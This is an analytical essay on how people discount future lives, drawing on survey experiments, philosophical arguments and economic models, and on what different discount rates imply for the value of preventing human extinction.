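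Even 0.86 may overstate the discounting a little. The chances went up in steps of ten percentage points, and Law recorded each switch at the midpoint of a step. Someone who valued both lives equally, and who chose the present when the chances were tied at 50 per cent, would be recorded as switching at 55 per cent. But the average also leaves out the people who discount most, those who would always save the present person whatever the odds, because it excludes everyone who never switched or who switched back and forth. Only 154 of the 489 participants gave a clear switching point at all four future dates.

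The next study gives reason to distrust the 0.86 altogether. Law changed only the number of people saved by the future option, raising it to ten. A person who valued a life in 100 years at 0.86 of a life today should have accepted about a 6 per cent chance of saving ten, but the participants wanted 51.8 per cent. Taken literally, that answer values each future life at just under a tenth of a life today. The yearly discount rate is about 0.16 per cent in the first study and 2.3 per cent in the second, even though the delay was the same and the task nearly the same. People seem to have compared the two percentages and largely ignored the number of lives.

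The direction of the results does hold up. People were more willing to help the future as the stated chance of success rose, and they still wanted better odds for people further in the future. Law concludes that uncertainty and distance both reduce willingness to help, and that each strengthens the other's effect. But the remaining effect of distance could still come from uncertainty if participants did not believe the stated odds, since it is hard to see how anyone could know that an action today has a 50 per cent chance of saving one particular person in the year 102,000.

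Another of the studies suggests that people do adjust such figures. Law told 960 participants that, according to experts, there was at best a 10, 50 or 90 per cent certainty that efforts today could reduce future risks. Those who read 10 per cent rated their own certainty at 39 per cent on average, and those who read 90 per cent rated it at 72 per cent. The expert figure had no significant effect on concern for future generations. In a larger study of 1,803 people, participants who read the higher figure did feel slightly more obliged to help future people and supported laws protecting them slightly more.

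Law also checked whether caring little about the future leads people to convince themselves that it is uncertain. In the last study, some participants read an argument that everyone's welfare matters equally whenever they live. Reading it made them slightly more concerned about future people but no more certain that anyone could help those people. This is some evidence that doubt reduces concern and isn't just an excuse for indifference, although one short reading exercise is a weak test of attitudes people have held for years.

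### Social distance

People who will live in a hundred years are also strangers, so some of the discounting in these surveys may be social discounting. Psychologists measure social discounting by asking, for example, how much money a person would give up so that her closest friend, or the hundredth-closest person she knows, could have some.

Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, argues that social distance most plausibly explains how people treat future generations. Greene accepts that people seem to have pure time preferences about their own pleasures and pains, but thinks that when they trade off different people's welfare, they favour those who are socially close to them. A choice can show this social bias without any bias towards the present, as when someone would rather help her own great-grandchild in 2100 than a stranger today. Greene also argues that social bias is a better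 moral reason than time bias for discounting future people's welfare, and that economists can now measure social bias well enough to use it instead.

Some of the survey results fit the idea that social distance matters. British respondents were generous to future people when the question described them as their children's and grandchildren's generations. In Law's experiments, the weight people gave to one life fell only from 0.86 at 100 years to 0.76 at 100,000 years. A constant yearly rate that gave 0.86 after one century would leave practically nothing after a thousand centuries. If social distance matters, the curve should flatten in this way, because everyone born after one's great-grandchildren is about equally a stranger. But people may also have trouble imagining the difference between 1,000 and 100,000 years, which would flatten the curve too.

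*Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment* (Law, Amormino and colleagues, 2026) tested the two explanations against each other. It measured social discounting, temporal discounting and attitudes to future generations in 5,801 undergraduates at 35 universities in 12 countries. Students who discounted less by social distance also discounted future generations less and were more concerned about them. The same was true of students who discounted less by time, but social discounting was the stronger predictor.

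This supports half of Greene's claim. If only social bias were at work, it is hard to see why students who are patient about their own rewards should also care more about future generations. However, the study may understate the role of time, because measures of individual time discounting also pick up shortage of cash, doubt about payment and other factors, and a noisy measure predicts less. The results are also correlations, so a student who is generally generous or thoughtful might score well on every task. Consistent with this, Law and colleagues found that students with strong and lasting concern for future generations discounted less in all three domains.

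Social distance does not easily explain the results for the shortest delays in Cropper's table. The median respondent treated saving 2.3 people in five years as equal to saving one now, and the weight given to future lives fell fastest over this period. Yet nearly everyone whose life a programme could save in five years is already alive, and is no more of a stranger than the people it could save today. The drop must have another cause, such as doubt about the programme, a feeling that deaths happening now are more urgent, or pure time preference.

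## What the findings mean for the priority of preventing extinction

If welfare counts for less only because it comes later, human extinction would be a smaller loss, and preventing it would deserve less money and effort. To see how much less, suppose that the welfare of everyone alive adds up to the same amount every year until humanity dies out. Pure time preference lowers the weight on each later year at a rate δ. The extinction hazard h lowers the chance that anyone will be there to enjoy it. In years of present welfare, the future is then worth

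$$V=\int_0^\infty e^{-(\delta+h)t}\,dt=\frac{1}{\delta+h}$$

where both rates compound continuously. Cutting the risk of immediate extinction by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × V. With Stern's hazard of 0.1 per cent a year:

| Pure time preference δ | Value of the future | Value of a one-point cut in risk | Share of the value more than a century away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 years | 10 years | 90% |
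| 1% | 91 years | 11 months | 33% |
| 3.8% | 26 years | 3 months | 2% |
| 28.5% | 3.5 years | 13 days | almost none |

The 3.8 per cent rate is the median for lives a century away in Cropper's survey, and 28.5 per cent is the continuous form of the 33 per cent mean that Matousek and colleagues calculated for individuals. Neither is an estimate of pure time preference, so the last two rows show only what would follow if someone used them as one. Even at 3.8 per cent the stakes are large, because three months of life for each of 8 billion people comes to 2 billion years.

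The formula omits the growth term in the Ramsey rule because that term applies only to extra consumption. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in the appendix on discounting in *The Precipice* (2020) that the question here is whether there will be any future at all, and that being richer does not make this matter less. However, the formula assumes that it is a loss if future people never exist. Someone who rejects this assumption can have a δ of zero and still think that extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills.

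The extinction hazard affects the value of the future most when δ is low. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent a year is at least ten times too high, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. If δ is zero, a hazard of 0.01 per cent makes the future worth 10,000 years instead of 1,000, but at a δ of 3.8 per cent the lower hazard hardly changes its value. Someone who finds the two hazards equally likely should average the values, not the rates, which gives 5,500 years when δ is zero, the same as a known hazard of 0.018 per cent.

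### When the rate cancels out

Some decisions about extinction do not depend on δ. *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (Ord, 2024) generalises a result that the economist Charles Jones found for advanced AI. Suppose humanity has a probability s of surviving the development of a new technology, which would then permanently multiply everyone's welfare by k. Developing it is worth skV and not developing it is worth V, so the risk is worth taking if s is greater than 1/k. The discount rate δ affects only V, which cancels out of the comparison. A technology that doubled welfare would therefore justify up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction at any discount rate.

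That comparison is between taking the risk now and never having the technology. As Ord notes, δ matters again if waiting would make the technology safer. Suppose a technology would double welfare but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, which a delay would remove. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent from other causes, a delay of up to 20 years is worthwhile if δ is zero. The limit falls to under two years at a δ of 1 per cent, and to about six months at 3.8 per cent.

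### Beyond a hundred years

Cropper's longest delay was a century, and the medians up to that point fit very different curves. If the weight on a life keeps falling by a factor of 44 every century, a life 1,000 years away has a weight of 1/44¹⁰, or about 4 in 10¹⁷. But the measured rates fell as the delay grew. A power law, in which the weight falls by the same factor each time the delay doubles, can also pass through the medians of 6 lives at 25 years and 44 lives at 100 years. The number of lives t years away that equal one life today is then

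$$44\left(\frac{t}{100}\right)^{1.44}$$

and a life 1,000 years away has a weight of about 1 in 1,200.

The curve is only an illustration. It uses two of the five medians and fits the others badly. It equates one present life with 16 lives in 50 years, where the median was 11, and it makes a life 5 years from now worth more than a present one. The survey answers give no reason to prefer it to another curve that flattens.

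The constant-rate and power-law curves differ by more than thirteen orders of magnitude at 1,000 years, but by much less on the value of the whole future. Without the hazard, everything after the first century is worth 0.6 years of present welfare at the constant rate and about 5 years under the power law. With no discounting and a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, it is worth about 900 years. Whether the weight ever stops falling matters more than which of the two curves is used. In one of Law's experiments, people gave a life 100,000 years away a weight of 0.76. If that weight applied to everyone born after the first century, their welfare would be worth nearly 700 years with the same hazard. People mostly ignored the number of lives in Law's next experiment, which is a reason not to rely on this figure.

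### Whether people's preferences should decide

Economists who take the descriptive view think policy should follow the preferences people actually have. One version starts from market returns. If investments earn 5 per cent, consumption grows by 2 per cent and η is 1.5, then the Ramsey rule implies a δ of 2 per cent. A government that accepts lower returns on public projects could have done more for later generations by investing the money in the market. This is a good reason to reject a dam with poor returns, but a weaker reason to tolerate a risk of extinction, because no investment can compensate people for never existing.

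The other version of the argument appeals to democracy. If citizens care less about the distant future, a government that gives it equal weight is overriding them. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit respond by distinguishing whether a government should override a majority that discounts the future from whether the majority is right to discount it. Democracy bears on the first question, but knowing what most people think doesn't help a citizen answer the second.

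Cowen and Parfit argue prescriptively that δ should be whatever rate people can justify, which they think is zero. They ask the reader to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted another helping of dessert. It is hard to believe that her pleasure was more important because it came two thousand years earlier. In their view, distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. Considerations such as uncertainty often go with distance in time, but not always to the same degree, so they think a policymaker should count each one separately where it applies. Ord also sets δ at zero and discounts only for the chance of catastrophe.

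The main worry about a zero rate is that it would require people to sacrifice too much. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under some assumptions, each generation would have to save at least two-thirds of its income, which he called "an incredible and unacceptable strain". Parfit thought this shows at most that there is a limit to the sacrifices morality can require of one generation. Discounting is a clumsy way to express such a limit, because it also makes future deaths count for little when preventing them would require almost no sacrifice.

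Even someone who accepts the descriptive view needs a discount rate, and surveys about future lives do not establish one, because the implied rate changes with the question. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, highlights two of Frederick's results that imply different rates. The median respondent said that a programme would have to save 324 lives 100 years from now to be as good as one that saved 100 this year, which implies a rate of about 1.2 per cent a year. Yet 64 per cent said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year, which implies a rate of zero. If the annual risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth about 78 undiscounted years at the first rate and 1,000 at the second.

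Lloyd thinks the two answers are compatible, because people may believe that both deaths are equally bad but that they have a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. That is possible, but doubt about a programme that will take a century to work would explain the figure of 324 just as well.

### Partiality between generations

Philosophers' usual objection to pure time preference is that a person's date of birth does not make her less deserving or her needs less pressing. In *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, Kelleher (2017) replies that the standard version of this criticism wrongly assumes that economists must judge outcomes from no one's point of view in particular. Economists can use the same formula to work out what people alive today have reason to do, and those people may have reason to favour some people over others. Kelleher concludes that pure time preference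 might be defensible in some circumstances, but he ends with a further argument that, if sound, would defeat its usual form.

Andreas Mogensen, in *'The only ethical argument for positive δ'?* (2022), tries to supply such a reason. He cares more about his wife than about other people without thinking that others have a lower moral status. In the same way, people may care most about their children, somewhat less about their grandchildren, and less again about each later generation. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship. It is not strictly pure time preference, because the reason for discounting is family ties, and the date is only a proxy for them. This fits Greene's view that social distance is a better reason for discounting than time is.

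Parfit had already raised two objections to this idea. The first was that special relationships make no difference when it comes to inflicting grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the reasons against doing so seem much stronger if that one person is your own child.

Parfit's second objection is stronger. He argues that kinship gives descendants extra weight on top of what everyone is owed, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. At a constant 1.5 per cent, the rate Nordhaus uses for δ, a person living 500 years from now has about 1/1,710 of the weight of a person alive today. Mogensen points out that kinship can justify this only for someone who would also put one member of her own group ahead of 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive.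 He therefore accepts that the rate must fall towards zero, and suggests that the weight should never drop below 1/500.

A lower limit of this kind keeps the weight on the distant future from falling to zero, but how much the future counts in total still depends on the extinction hazard and the size of the population. With today's population and an annual hazard of 0.1 per cent, giving all future welfare a weight of 1 in 500 makes the future worth only two years of present welfare. If the later population were a thousand times larger, the future would be worth 2,000 years. This is why Mogensen warns that his view may still require very great sacrifices from people alive now.

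Another difficulty is that kinship gives people no reason to favour some strangers over others. A Norwegian with no relatives in Bangladesh has no family reason to favour Bangladeshis alive today over those who will live in 2150. Mogensen answers that on global problems the relevant agent is everyone now alive, acting together, and every future person will be a descendant of someone in that group. He compares this to two mothers who can only rescue people by working together. Together they have most reason to save both their children, though neither has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to a stranger. The comparison makes the idea understandable, but he leaves open how a group's reasons arise from those of its members and whether any individual member must act on them.

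Lloyd goes further and argues that closeness in time matters in itself. He imagines someone who can stop either a missile that will kill 5,000 people in five days or one that will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many people he has asked would stop the first, which implies a discount rate of at least 0.26 per cent a year if they believed the stated numbers. He thinks closeness matters because people who live at nearly the same time can influence nearly the same future events, and this shared responsibility creates special duties between them, as friendship does. It is not obvious why shared responsibility would create such duties. By his own account, the argument does not apply to beings that lack moral agency, such as animals, so the duty to save them would not weaken with time. Lloyd also wants a lower limit on the weight given to future lives, because any constant positive discount rate would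 give saving one person today priority over saving a billion people far enough in the future, which he finds absurd.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) compares two surveys of people who had published on discounting. The first, in 2014, received answers from 197 economists, and the second, in 2016 and 2017, from 29 philosophers. Both surveys asked about horizons of more than 100 years. An earlier version of the paper, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, gives more of the answers on δ.

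| | Philosophers | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Social discount rate, median | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Social discount rate, mean | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| δ, median | 0% | 0.5% |
| δ, mean | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Chose a δ of zero | 64% | 25% |

A social discount rate of 2 per cent was acceptable to 77 per cent of the economists and to all but one of the philosophers who answered. Philosophers tended to choose a lower δ, but their median η was higher, at 1.25 against 1 for the economists. In a standard climate model these differences nearly cancel out, and the median views of the two groups give costs of $219 and $227 for a tonne of carbon dioxide.

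Differences in δ and η do not cancel out for extinction, because the value of having a future does not depend on η. With an annual hazard of 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 1,000 years at the philosophers' median δ and 167 years at the economists'. Two experts can therefore agree on a carbon tax but differ sixfold on the value of preventing extinction.

Only 14 philosophers gave a value for δ, and several commented that they disliked reducing the question to a number. Some of the positive answers were not pure time preference. In both groups, the most common reason for a δ above zero was the risk that humanity will die out, which one economist put at "0.2% or so". Adding h to such an answer would count that risk twice.

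The philosophers and economists surveyed also said how much weight justice towards future generations should have in setting the discount rate, as opposed to facts such as market returns. The average was 78.5 per cent among philosophers and 61.5 per cent among economists. Most experts in both fields rejected basing the rate on such facts alone, though some economists would use only market rates.

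### Whether a higher risk weakens the case for prevention

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that acknowledging the risk of extinction makes people less willing to pay to prevent it. In their model, humanity dies out in each period with probability M. If it survives, each person dies with probability m. No one has any pure time preference. A selfish person multiplies the value of next period's welfare by (1 − M)(1 − m), the chance that she will be alive. Someone who cares equally about all her descendants also counts births, at a rate b, so her discount factor is

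$$(1-M)(1-m)(1+b)$$

If births exactly replace deaths, the last two terms multiply to 1 and only 1 − M is left, because children can make up for a person's own death but not for extinction. People who come to believe in a higher M therefore discount the future more, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that these people will find investments in preventing extinction less attractive.

A higher M, which is h in the formula for the value of the future, does reduce the value of a cut in risk of a fixed size. If δ is zero and h rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, the value of the future falls from 1,000 years of welfare to 100, and the value of a one-percentage-point cut in immediate risk falls from ten years to one. But a higher hazard also means there is more risk to remove. Eliminating one year's hazard saves, with probability h, a future worth 1/(δ + h), so it is worth about h/(δ + h). If δ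 is zero, this is one year of welfare whatever the hazard. If δ is 1 per cent, it rises from 0.09 to 0.5 years as the hazard rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

The model also assumes that M stays constant forever and that people cannot change it. Many people who worry about extinction think that the danger is high now but could fall later. Suppose the hazard is 1 per cent a year for fifty years and 0.01 per cent a year after that. Reducing it to 0.01 per cent from the start would add about 3,900 years of present welfare if δ is zero, and about 5 years if δ is 3.8 per cent. In this case, acknowledging the present danger makes prevention more valuable, and pure time preference reduces that value far more than the hazard does.

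Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for measures that people believe would lower the risk. This exception covers most of the cases that matter, since people who pay to prevent extinction presumably expect their spending to help. The paradox may still describe how people behave when they feel threatened and see nothing they can do.

### Benefits to people alive now

Much of the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on δ, because catastrophes would also kill people alive today. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the programme would cost less than $400 billion and assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

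Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the programme would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and save about 181,500 American lives on average. US agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. At $7 million per life saved, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this benefit at 7 per cent a year for the full ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so their share of the benefit is about $517 billion, which is still well above the programme's cost.

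The 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the programme lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 points, the benefits to living Americans would be less than the $400 billion cost under these assumptions. But most of the other assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-point reduction is more likely. With that figure, a 3 per cent discount rate and the department's main value of $11.8 million per life, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. These benefits also exclude everyone who lives outside the United States.

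δ still matters for spending beyond this level, and for measures that do little for people alive today. The main example in the paper is a refuge in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save very few of the people now living, so nearly all its value lies in later generations. Shulman and Thornley would let governments pay for refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to, and $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. They expect this to achieve almost as much as a policy that gave future generations overwhelming weight, because the cheapest and most effective measures would come first. If returns fall more slowly than they expect, the choice of δ could still decide whether governments should spend far more.
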